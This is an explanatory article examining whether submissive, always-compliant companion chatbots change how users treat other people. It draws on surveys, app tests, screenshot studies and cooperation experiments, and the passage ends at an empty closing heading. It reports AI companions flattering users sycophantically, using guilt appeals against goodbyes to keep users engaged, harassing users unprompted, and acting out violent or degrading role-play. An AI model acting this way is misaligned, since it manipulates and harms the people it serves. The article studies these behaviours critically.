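# Can always-compliant companion AI change how users treat other people?

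## Companion AI and what unconditional compliance means

Companion AI is a chatbot that its makers designed, or its user adopted, for an ongoing personal relationship such as friendship or romance. Some companions are more agreeable than any friend or partner would be. Unconditional compliance means that a companion is designed to agree with the user, do what the user asks and stay, whatever the user says or does, including insulting it. The question is whether using such a companion changes how people think about and treat other people. Most of the worry concerns men with submissive "AI girlfriends" and their attitudes towards women, although women use companions too and many of the relationships are not romantic.

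In an invented example of unconditional compliance, a man tells his companion chatbot, which he has set up as a girlfriend, about an argument at work. When the chatbot gets his manager's name wrong, he calls it stupid and useless and threatens to delete it. It apologizes, says he has every right to be angry and promises to try harder to deserve him. He insults it again, and it apologizes again. An hour later, he asks what it would like to talk about, and it answers as affectionately as if nothing had happened.

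*Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) describes a user of the friendship app Replika who alternated between abusing his AI girlfriend, with insults and pretend hitting, and coming back to beg. A woman treated this way could have argued, told her friends or left. It is not obvious whether a man learns anything about women, or about people in general, from a companion that does none of these things.

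### Who uses companions

Companion AI is defined by use as well as design, because many companions began as something else. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who first asked chatbots to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Anthropic's Claude had declared their love for each other. "It just kind of happened," she said. Such cases are common enough that *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) could draw on more than 41,000 posts and comments from a single forum, r/MyBoyfriendisAI. Companies also build apps specifically to simulate intimacy, which Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues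 (2026) evaluated in *Playing Games with My Heart*.

The number of people who use companion AI depends heavily on the definition. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll which YouGov conducted in May 2026, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", including 30% of men, 24% of women, and more than a third of people under 50. But respondents only had to have used a chatbot in the past six months for one of seven purposes, which included entertainment. Two thirds of the group had used one for entertainment, while only 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. When Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the poll, asked the group to describe their relationship with AI, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante.

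Multiplying these percentages gives about 5% of American internet users who have gone to a chatbot for company when lonely, about 5% who regard one as something like a friend, and 2% to 3% who have had romantic chats. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result from a differently worded February 2026 survey, in which 4% of all American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. About one adult in twenty is a reasonable estimate for companionship in the ordinary sense. The 27% is better read as the share who have used a chatbot for anything personal or playful.

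The narrow counts probably miss some people, though. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot in their own terms.

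Use is more common among the young. The newest figures, from a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, show that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Specialised apps account for less of this than their notoriety suggests. In the Elon poll, 54% of the group named ChatGPT as the chatbot they used most, and 1% named Character.AI. The default behaviour of a few general-purpose chatbots therefore reaches far more people than that of any companion app.

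### Four properties that can vary separately

Unconditional compliance bundles together four things that a designer could turn up or down one at a time.

Agreement with users' opinions is the best-known form of compliance. It is part of a general tendency that researchers call sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's views and conduct more than the facts or fairness warrant. In the Elon University poll, 35% of the group said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

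Obedience to demands means that the companion drops a subject, changes its manner or plays out a scene when the user tells it to. Abuse tolerance is narrower and means that the user can insult, threaten or coerce the companion without objection or consequence.

The last property, inability to leave or refuse, concerns what the companion could do, regardless of how it actually behaves. An employee who has never disobeyed an order can still resign, and a boss who knows this takes it into account when speaking to them. Most companions have no comparable way to leave. Even when a chatbot declines something, the refusal may have little effect, because products can let the user edit the character's memory or personality or return it to an earlier state. Knox and colleagues worry that people will use such resets to bypass conflicts they would have to learn to repair with another person.

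Public criticism often treats these properties as one. *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, by Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that studies online radicalisation, tested Character.AI and two other companion apps and concluded that "sycophancy, sold as intimacy, erases consent by design". But the objection about consent concerns the companion's inability to refuse, and a companion could constantly contradict its user and still be unable to refuse. Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy from what they call unconditional amiability, a warmth towards the user that persists even while the system corrects a fact or refuses a harmful request.

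Some awkward cases show where the properties come apart.

| Case | Agrees with opinions | Obeys demands | Tolerates abuse | Unable to leave or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite assistant that carries out tasks | Not necessarily | Yes | Often | Largely |
| Companion in a submissive role the user chose | Within the role | Within the role | Within the role | Depends on the system behind the role |
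| Companion that objects but never leaves | Not necessarily | Partly | Objects, with no consequence | Cannot leave |
| Possessive companion | No | No | Varies | Cannot leave |

Nobody minds when a polite assistant obeys a request to reformat a spreadsheet, because no reasonable colleague would refuse it. Obedience becomes interesting only when a person in the same position would have grounds to refuse. Staying calm while a user swears is a separate behavior, abuse tolerance, and it can occur without companionship.

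Compliance is harder to judge when the user has asked for a submissive character, and role-play is a large part of what people do with these products. In the chat histories that 237 of the Character.AI users gave Zhang and colleagues, 68% of sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play and 31% contained risky or dark scenarios. The submissiveness of a fictional character the user requested is weak evidence of how the system is designed. It matters more whether the system has limits of its own, such as dropping the role once the user is plainly no longer playing. When two people role-play, the one playing the submissive part can stop. A system that plays a defiant, sharp-tongued girlfriend written by the user is still complying, because the user asked for the defiance.

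A companion that says an insult was hurtful and then carries on as before falls short of full abuse tolerance, because it objects. But the insult still has no consequences for the user. The objection might serve as a useful reminder, or it might teach the user that objections are safe to ignore. We can't tell from the definition which would happen.

Possessive companion chatbots do not seem compliant, because they resist their users, although they never leave them. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user whose companion said he would prefer that the user date nobody else. They also cite research in which popular companions often responded to goodbyes with appeals to guilt.

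### How training and product design produce compliance

Companies can build servile chatbots without meaning to, partly because of how they train them on human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The company trains a second model to predict those picks, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters even slightly favour answers that take their side, the second model learns that preference, and each round of adjustment makes the chatbot more likely to side with users. Knox and colleagues cite research in which even carefully curated ratings from professionals encouraged sycophancy. They also cite a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after finding that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

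Ratings explain well why companions agree with users, but customisation probably matters more for why they obey. Anyone who creates a character on Character.AI writes its name, personality and rules of behaviour, so a user who wants deference can specify it. In the Elon poll, 28% of the group had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had given it a gender. In Rainie and Husser's breakdown, 48% of the men who had set a gender chose female and 46% chose male, while 67% of the women chose female. This does not fit the stereotype of the made-to-order girlfriend very well, though only about 160 people answered that question, so the percentages are rough.

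Companies may also make companions compliant to keep customers, since a companion that left its users would lose its maker subscriptions or attention. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement and meant it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". They also suggest a subtler cause, that designers serve what users want in the moment over what they would want on reflection, as when someone hands a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit. A user may enjoy a companion that never argues and still wish, on reflection, that it sometimes did. Knox and colleagues offer all of these links as hypotheses. Clinging and guilt can also keep customers, so the retention motive does not favour only compliance.

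### What might change in the user

"Treating people differently" covers at least four outcomes, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. The man in the opening exchange can illustrate all four.

A male user might privately come to think that women take offence too easily or try to control men. Psychologists call such openly antagonistic attitudes hostile sexism. The standard questionnaire they use to measure it also measures benevolent sexism, which praises women while treating them as weak or in need of male protection. A companion that is always sweet and helpless might strengthen benevolent sexism without affecting hostile sexism.

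His beliefs about what others accept might shift while his own opinions stay the same. He could still think it wrong to shout at a girlfriend, yet come to believe that most men do it and most women tolerate it. His expectations of partners might change separately, so that he now expects forgiveness within the hour, or someone awake and attentive at two in the morning. His behaviour might also change, such as how he treats a real woman when she gets a name wrong. Researchers can measure opinions, beliefs and expectations with a questionnaire, but behaviour, which most people care about more, is much harder to observe.

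The same four outcomes apply to a woman whose companion AI sides with her in every quarrel with her sister. She may become slower to apologise even if she holds no prejudice against anyone.

### Carryover and selection

Suppose a survey finds that men who use submissive AI companions score higher on hostile sexism than men who do not. One explanation is carryover, in which interacting with an AI changes how someone later treats or judges people. Another is selection, in which men who already held those attitudes chose the product. A third factor, such as a bitter divorce, could also produce both the attitude and the purchase. These explanations can combine if hostile men seek out submissive companions and using them makes the men more hostile.

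In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Gault reports that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, which fits the first explanation.

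Selection is a bigger problem for companion AI than for films or games, because users often write the companion's character as well as choosing the product. If the men with the most servile companions are also the most sexist, that might only mean that sexist men write servile characters.

The cleanest remedy is an experiment that randomly assigns people to chatbots, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. The comparison group determines what the experiment tests. Knox and colleagues define harm against two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a better-designed one. Comparing companion users with people who have no companion tests the effect of companionship as a whole. To test the effect of compliance, researchers have to compare a compliant companion with one that objects, refuses or leaves.

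The correlation r measures the strength of an association on a scale from -1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues found r = -0.11 between being single and the size of a person's social network, so single people tended to have slightly smaller networks, but relationship status accounted for only about 1% of the variation (0.11 squared). The effect size d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread. With d = 0.2, the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so an r of 0.11 corresponds to a d of about 0.22.

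Effects of that size are small for any one person, but they can meaningfully increase the share of people with extreme scores. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average grows from 2.3% to 3.6%.

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when positive results are published more often than null ones. If 20 teams test for an effect that does not exist, using the usual 5% threshold, about one will get a positive result by chance, and a journal that prints only that team's paper will mislead its readers. Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, guards against a related problem within a single study. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, and committing to one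 outcome in advance reduces that chance to 5%.

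## How submissive companions respond to abuse and how users treat them

Abuse tolerance only matters if some users are abusive and some companions tolerate it. Both are easy to document, but how often either happens is much harder to find out because companies hold almost all of the conversations.

### From voice assistants to companions

The public argument about submissive machines began with voice assistants. In 2017, as the MeToo movement drew attention to sexual harassment, journalists insulted and propositioned Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant. The assistants, most of which had female voices, tended to reply coyly or submissively. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, took up the complaint in a 2019 report, *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title is a reply Siri used to give when a user called it a "bitch".

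*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) reports that Amazon specified in its guidelines that Alexa has no gender, and that Apple dropped Siri's default female voice in 2021. The assistants' replies to abuse also became more assertive. In March 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa add-on that answers sexist insults by explaining why they are sexist. Lima and Morisseau suspect that such lectures annoy people more than they improve their behavior.

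By 2022 the worry had moved to companions. The technology site Futurism had reported on Reddit posts by several abusive Replika users, including the one Taylor described. Some of them boasted about the abuse, although most people on the forum thought it wrong to berate the chatbots. One commenter could not decide whether the abuse was practice for hurting real people or a harmless way to let out aggression. Replika could reply "stop that", but its objection had no consequences. The posts show that some people abuse their companions, but they are too few to indicate how the rest of Replika's users, about 7 million at the time, behaved.

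Replika's maker later trained the chatbot to "stand up for itself". The company said this worked "reasonably well in short contexts", which is a significant limitation because people talk to Replika for months.

### Tests of companion apps

Several testers have since posed as difficult users. Diverting Hate acted out four scenarios, sending 102 prompts to three apps, Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI. The Young Men Research Project published the results as a guest post.

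| What the user did | CrushOn.AI | Character.AI | Kindroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from his friends | Told him he needed nobody else | Encouraged other relationships, then promised to stay forever | Approved of the withdrawal |
| Asked the companion to play a real woman who had rejected him | Complied at once | Complied within three prompts | Complied, after a disclaimer |
| Ordered it to have no opinions or limits of its own | Accepted every order | Accepted every order | Resisted |
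| Said women are incapable of loyalty, then that he was hurt | Partly agreed, then reassured him | Disagreed, then comforted him | Disagreed, then comforted him |

The third scenario, a series of eight commands, comes closest to testing unconditional compliance. By the end, Character.AI's companion was describing itself as existing only for the user's desires, while Kindroid's replied, "I'm not yours to own." So companies choose whether their companions submit. Diverting Hate treats the fourth scenario as another failure because the companions stopped arguing once the user presented his views as pain. That seems harsh, since a sensible friend might also have told him, as Character.AI's companion did, that feeling hurt did not make him a misogynist.

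None of the four scenarios involved insulting or threatening the companion, so they tested agreement and obedience more than tolerance of abuse. Two other testers came closer to testing how companions respond to abuse. In an account published by 1News (2025), a researcher set up a submissive character on the app Nomi, and in under 90 minutes it had gone along with increasingly violent and degrading scenarios. The writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on another app, EVA AI. The character said no and described itself shuddering, but the app continued the scene.

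Tests like these can show that a product can behave a certain way, but not how often it does. Diverting Hate's 102 prompts amount to eight or nine for each scenario on each app, which suggests that the testers ran each conversation about once. Chatbots can answer the same message differently every time, so a single run cannot distinguish an app that always gives in from one that gives in half the time. Kindroid might have yielded on a second attempt. The testers also wrote the prompts to find weaknesses and did not try them on a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

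McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, cover much more ground, through a literature review, 15 interviews and a workshop. They sort chatbots' involvement in violence against women and girls into four categories:

- Chatbot-driven abuse, which the chatbot starts, for example by sending unwanted sexual messages.
- Chatbot-enabled abuse, in which it helps a user to harm someone, for example with advice on stalking.
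- Chatbot-simulated abuse, in which it acts out rape or other violence with the user in role-play.
- Chatbot-normalising abuse, in which it makes violence or contempt seem acceptable. When one user wrote that women are "bitches", Replika agreed.

Simulation and normalisation are most relevant to whether users' treatment of companions carries over to other people. McGlynn and colleagues argue that simulating abuse can desensitise users and let them rehearse it, but they did not measure either effect. Only 16 of the 2,345 results in their literature search were relevant, and nine of those relied on data from 2023 or earlier. They excluded men's abuse of chatbots, which they call concerning but outside their study, so their report does not show how people treat companions.

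Some companies openly offer bots that tolerate abuse. Chub AI, a site where users share characters, had 11.3 million visits in January 2026. Its content policy includes the line "Abuse the bots, not each other", and "domestic abuse" is one of the standard tags for describing a character.

### Hostile conversations that users shared

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied conversations that users had started themselves. They collected about 39,500 screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. They ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text from 0 to 1 for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 27% of the conversations, at least one score was above 0.5.

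The companions often went along with abusive messages. Chu and colleagues used an AI model to classify the replies. It labelled about 45% of replies to harassment, and 60% to 70% of replies to sexual or violent messages, as playing along or flirting. Refusals made up less than 10%. These figures are rough because the model's labels matched human judgement only 61% of the time.

Playing along is also different from submitting. In one example from Chu and colleagues, a user swears at a companion and it screams back, demanding to know what the user's problem is. This mirroring is nearly the opposite of how the endlessly apologetic girlfriend that critics have in mind would respond. Across the whole sample, companions were on average less angry than their users, but they got angrier when their users did. They copied anger more weakly than affection. A one-point rise in the user's anger score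 went with a 0.11-point rise in the anger score of the companion's next message, compared with 0.33 for joy.

Chu and colleagues write that users "overwhelmingly" initiate the harm, but their counts for harassment are closer. Users began harassing in the opening turn of 827 conversations, and chatbots did so in 679. From the second turn onwards, more chatbots than users began harassing. Some companions harass users without provocation. According to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, researchers found more than 800 user reviews of Replika that mention harassment, some dating back to 2017.

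Humour was the most common theme in other forum members' comments on the harmful replies, making up over a quarter of the topics. These commenters were less disapproving than the ones Taylor described, but they were joking about what the chatbots had written, while Taylor's commenters were judging the users.

### An experiment on exploiting AI partners

Screenshots cannot show whether people treat an AI worse because it is female, since users usually choose its gender. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) varied the gender themselves in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*. In July 2023, they had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperative partner earned 100.

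Participants played one round with each partner. A label described the partner as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. A computer actually picked every partner's move at random. Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so the researchers could separate two reasons for defecting. Some people defected because they expected their partner to do the same. Others expected cooperation and defected to take advantage of it, which Bazazi and colleagues call exploitation.

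People cooperated with female-labelled AI 55% of the time and with male-labelled AI 40% of the time. But 49% of their defections against female-labelled partners, human or AI, were exploitation, compared with 18% for male-labelled partners. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections when the partner was a female AI. LMU, one of the universities involved, accordingly announced in a press release, *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), that people exploit "female" AI and distrust "male" AI.

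A calculation from the paper's percentages makes the result look less like hostility to women. About 73% of participants expected a female-labelled partner to cooperate, compared with 40% for a male-labelled one. Among those who expected cooperation, 28% defected whether the partner was labelled female or male. Participants had more opportunities to cheat female-labelled partners because they trusted them more often.

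This calculation combines human and AI partners, but participants exploited partners labeled as AI more often, in about 21% of games compared with 14% for partners labeled as human. Men were only slightly more inclined to exploit their partner than women were. Exploitation accounted for 43% of men's defections against AI and 38% of women's.

For companion AI, the expectation of cooperation may therefore matter more than the female label, and unconditional compliance makes that expectation as strong as possible. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a more direct test, in which participants exchanged messages with partners they knew to be AI before deciding whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less often with agents that almost always cooperated.

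These games are limited evidence of how people treat companion AI. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that 36% of Americans cooperated with AI and 49% with humans, while Japanese participants treated the two almost identically, so results from British participants may not hold elsewhere. Taking points from a stranger in a single round is also very different from repeatedly abusing a companion.

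### Women with compliant male partners

Women build deferential companions too. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* (Huang, Zou and Huang, 2025) analysed 2,485 posts by women in a forum for human-AI romance on Douban, a Chinese social network. In more than a third of the posts, women admired gentle, affectionate male characters, known in Chinese as the "milky puppy" type. One woman found the men around her too assertive, so she gave her AI boyfriend a shy personality. Another told hers every day to help whenever someone upset her, and after two weeks it regularly asked whether anything had upset her.

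Some of the women enjoyed not having to be considerate. One wrote that she could ignore her AI boyfriend's messages whenever she felt like it, because he had no feelings to hurt. Another liked that AI lovers dealt with any emotion she threw at them "without any fuss". Like the Replika users, these women were taking advantage of their companions' tolerance, though they describe something closer to neglect than cruelty.

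Other women trained their companions to behave like a "dominant CEO" who gave them orders. Some companions did not do as they were told. In about 10% of the posts, a companion the user had set up as a boyfriend turned out to be attracted to men. One woman tried to make hers straight and gave up when he objected.

A compliant companion may even help women who are used to giving way. Several posters practised turning down sexual advances from companions that accepted the refusal, and one concluded that saying no "shouldn't be difficult". Another had taught her companion to ask "What do you think?" instead of deciding for her, and six months later she noticed that she had brought the same habits to dating a real person. If she is right, what she practised with the companion carried over in a good way. But Huang and colleagues found only a small group who reported anything similar, and enthusiasts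 on a forum for AI romance are likely to remember the benefits.

### How common abuse is

Lima and Morisseau object that nobody outside the companies knows how often people abuse AI. Apple, Amazon and Google do not release their customers' conversations, so researchers usually write the insults themselves and record the replies, or ask volunteers to judge the exchange. Researchers can learn about the assistants this way, but little about the users.

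They also argue that many insults may be playful or, like other swearing, a way of letting off steam. Amazon's European stores offer free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner, so some people evidently enjoy trading abuse with a machine. Lima and Morisseau describe an older study of conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot, in which insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversation between people. The researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless.

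This second argument is more convincing for voice assistants than for companions. Swearing at a speaker that has misheard a song title probably means very little. A man who repeatedly attacks his AI girlfriend and then begs her forgiveness is doing something more sustained. He might still be acting out a story, and someone reading the transcript might not be able to tell.

In about 1,950 of the companion conversations in the screenshots, or 5%, users sent a message within the first four turns that the moderation tool scored as harassment. This estimate is rough. People tend to post dramatic moments, which would make it too high, but they may also hide their worst behaviour, which would make it too low. The score also does not distinguish malice from play. Still, the estimate suggests that only a minority of conversations involve harassment, even on forums where users show off strange ones.

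Conversation logs would give a much better answer, and researchers have already analysed them on a large scale. McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play accounted for over 12% of queries. Some people will also volunteer private conversations with companions, as 237 Character.AI users did for Zhang and colleagues. Neither project counted abuse of the chatbot, and no company appears to have published such a count. Even a reliable count would not show whether the same users also mistreat people.

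Governments could ask companies how many users repeatedly abuse their companions and how the companions respond. Commercial chatbots currently lack independent safety testing and incident reporting, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). But eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, has already issued notices requiring the makers of Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi to explain in detail how they protect children.

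## How a compliant machine could change the way people treat each other

A man who insults an AI girlfriend every evening might never say such things to a woman. For the companion to change how he treats people, four things have to be true:

1. He practises a pattern of behaviour with it, such as insulting it or ordering it about.
2. The pattern pays off.
3. His mind files the pattern with what he knows about human relationships, so that he falls back on it when he deals with a person.
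4. Other people do not correct it.

The argument fails if any of these is false, although some of the routes described further on need fewer of them.

### Practice and reward

Some users do practise abuse, as the Replika posts show, but only about 5% of the conversations that Chu and colleagues collected contained early harassment by the user. Giving orders is much more common. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, point out that people write to chatbots in more direct, command-like language than they use with each other, with less hedging and fewer courtesies. If anything carries over to how users treat other people, brusqueness is more likely than cruelty because more users practise it.

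Users who insult a companion AI may not be practising the same act as insulting a person. Someone who shouts at his partner sees her face and knows she will remember it, which isn't true of typing an insult to a fictional character. Few people would say that a novelist who writes a bully's dialogue for a year is practising bullying. This objection is weaker for text messages, because a man who argues by text with both his girlfriend and his AI companion uses the same phone and often the same words.

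Whether the pattern rewards users depends on what they want. Someone who wants submission gets it at once, and someone who only wants an answer can skip saying please. Even a user who gains nothing from an insult avoids the usual consequences, such as a row or a day of silence. But instant forgiveness may be dull. Some of the women on Douban trained their companions to give them orders, and the Replika user in Taylor's article alternated abuse with begging, so he probably wanted more than submission. If users get bored of effortless apologies, the pattern may die out by itself.

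### Whether users respond to a chatbot as a person

Research on how people respond to computers gives some reason to think that users might put a companion in the same mental category as people. Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, an idea known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. In their best-known experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer taught Stanford students about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other. People tend to show the same politeness when an interviewer asks them to rate the interviewer's own performance. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, the students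 denied having been polite, which suggested that the response was automatic.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average score of 5.7 (d = -0.03). The original had only ten students in each group, so its result may have been a fluke. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s and no longer is. Participants in the new experiment may also have assumed that the two computers were connected, and so been polite to both.

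The failed replication matters less for companions because the desktop referred to itself as "this computer" and never implied that it had emotions, whereas a companion has a name and says it loves the user. But Heyselaar also cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and felt less intimacy with it each time. If social responses to machines wear off like that, short experiments will overstate how much long-term users' behavior toward a companion carries over to people.

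Nass and colleagues studied how people apply human manners to machines. Even a successful replication would not have been evidence of carryover, in which people apply what they learned with machines to each other.

Guingrich and Graziano (2024) argue in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* that the way people treat an AI carries over to how they treat other people when they perceive the AI as conscious in the way a human is. Their explanation relies on schemas, the mental models people use to make sense of new examples of a familiar kind of thing. A user who perceives feelings in a companion activates the same schema as when he deals with a person, so how he treats one can influence how he treats the other. This argument doesn't depend on whether the AI really is conscious.

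A user can perceive a mind in a machine without believing it has one. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which 469 people answered questions about a person or one of three robots. Participants explained the humanlike robots' behaviour in terms of mental states, but this was unrelated to whether they said the robot had a mind. So a user who insists that his AI girlfriend is only software may still respond to it as he would to a person, and a survey of his beliefs would not detect this.

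The evidence that perceived consciousness controls carryover is weaker. Guingrich and Graziano cite a video game experiment with 184 players, in which people were more generous to a stranger after playing with a helpful teammate they believed to be human. When they believed a computer controlled the helpful teammate, they expected less of the stranger and gave less. This fits the theory, but the experiment tested belief that the teammate was human, and companion users don't normally believe that about their companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich, 2025) later had people spend ten minutes a day with a companion or on word games for three weeks. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social lives, but those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships. They weren't assigned to see it that way, so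 they may just have been more inclined to report effects.

If carryover depends on how human a chatbot seems, careless rudeness should carry over most from chatbots that seem partly human, rather than from the most humanlike ones. Someone who regards a chatbot as a tool will order it about freely but learn little about people from doing so. Someone who regards it as a person will probably treat it with more care, and so have less rudeness to carry over. Deliberate cruelty may not follow this pattern, since a man who wants to degrade a woman may prefer the chatbot that imitates one most convincingly.

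### Correction by other people

Even a habit that carries over to people may not last, because people object to bad treatment. A simple learning rule with invented numbers illustrates what determines whether it lasts.

Let V be the strength of a habit, such as snapping at someone who makes a mistake, from 0 to 1. Each exchange changes V by a(L - V), where a is the speed of learning and L is the level towards which the experience pushes the habit. For a companion that always gives in, L is 1. If a = 0.1 and V starts at 0, V is 0.1 after one exchange, 0.19 after two, and 1 - 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, after 20.

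If 30% of the habit generalises to people, the user's tendency to snap at a person starts near 0.26. Each person who objects moves it a tenth of the way to L = 0. After ten objections, it has fallen to 0.26 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.09.

That is reassuring for someone who sees a lot of people. But a user can have 20 exchanges with a chatbot in half an hour, while ten objections from people might take months, and most users will go back to the companion in between. Suppose that each week a user has 20 companion exchanges, which push his tendency back up towards 0.3, and then has ten encounters with people who object. His tendency at the end of each week settles at about 0.10. With two objections a week it settles at about 0.24, and with none it reaches 0.30, the highest value the assumptions allow.

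Losing human contact would therefore matter even if the companion had only a modest effect. A user who gave up friends for a companion would lose people who might have corrected him, and if he snapped at the people who remained, some of them would avoid him too. In this model, contact with people who don't object does not help. Waiters, junior staff and frightened partners are the safest people to snap at because they are the least likely to object.

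People who meet repeated objections may also learn that companions and humans require different behaviour. The rule leaves this learning out, but it would lower the 30% itself, and the result is very sensitive to that figure. If only 5% of the habit generalised, the tendency would start at 0.04, and others would have little to correct.

### Routes to worse treatment of people

Practice can change people in several ways, some of which do not involve practising bad behaviour. These ways put different users at risk, and researchers would need different tests to detect them.

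In habit learning, repetition ties a response to a cue until the response happens without a decision, even if the user's opinions don't change. If habits formed with a companion AI carry over to people, this should happen mainly when users are tired or distracted, and more in text messages than face to face, because messages look more like the chat. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study of 18 families who had voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. Its researchers reported that the aggressive tone of children's loud commands carried over into their conversations with family and friends. One parent said of a son who shouted when ignored, "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." This describes carryover well, but it is one parent's interpretation, and children also shouted at inattentive parents before voice assistants existed.

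Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots of all kinds. They use the term "norm leakage" for when people carry habits from talking with AI into how they talk to and judge each other. In their account, users find that terse commands work as well as polite requests, so they stop being polite. Because chatbots are also deferential, users rarely have to justify themselves or clear up a misunderstanding. Users then become even blunter, and some may come to expect other people to be as capable and undemanding as chatbots.

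Gu and colleagues compare the way behavior toward chatbots might carry over to people with findings that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. Such spillover is more likely between situations that seem similar, so the researchers expect more of it from today's fluent chatbots than from older ones. But someone may recycle in both places because they care about the environment, without either habit causing the other. Similarly, someone who is curt with both chatbots and people may just be a curt person.

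Norm leakage is still a hypothesis. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged others more harshly after dealing with an AI, but most of these measured short-term effects, while the hypothesis is about habits that build up with repeated use. They acknowledge that curtness might stay confined to chatbots, and that messaging apps already encourage people to be brief. To distinguish norm leakage from texting habits, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their messages to others became blunter after they started using chatbots heavily.

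Users might also learn a relationship script, which is a remembered sequence of what happens between two people in particular roles, such as an insult, then an apology, then renewed affection. A man who learned this script from a submissive AI girlfriend would probably treat girlfriends differently but colleagues the same as before, whereas a habit of snapping would affect whoever annoyed him. He could also learn the script by reading someone else's chats, without practising it himself.

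In self-perception, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A man who notices that he insults his companion every night may infer that he has a low opinion of women. This should happen only if he thinks he chose to insult it and meant what he said, so abuse that he regards as role-play, or that an experimenter told him to type, should not change his attitudes. This makes the effect hard to study. Randomly assigning people to abuse a chatbot ensures that the results don't just reflect who chooses to do it, but it also takes away the choice that self-perception requires.

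A companion AI could raise users' expectations of other people even if they treat it well. A woman who is always kind to her AI boyfriend may still come to find her husband inattentive by comparison. If companions have this effect, satisfaction with real partners should fall among polite and abusive users alike, without any rise in hostility. A companion that refused all abuse but was always available could have the same effect.

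Desensitisation is the weakening of an emotional reaction through repeated exposure. A companion that cries or pleads should desensitise its user more than one that cheerfully ignores every insult, because it gives the user distress to react to. Researchers could test for this by measuring whether users' heart rates respond less when they later see a person in distress. If desensitisation is an important route, a companion that objects to abuse but never acts on the objection could be worse than one that does not object.

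A companion can change how users treat other people by validating their side of a conflict. For example, it might tell a woman that she was right to stop speaking to her sister. This could influence her even if she has never mistreated the companion and doesn't think it is conscious. The effect should appear quickly in how she handles that quarrel, with little change in how she treats strangers. ChatGPT could have this effect as easily as a dedicated companion.

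### Reasons to expect no harm, or some good

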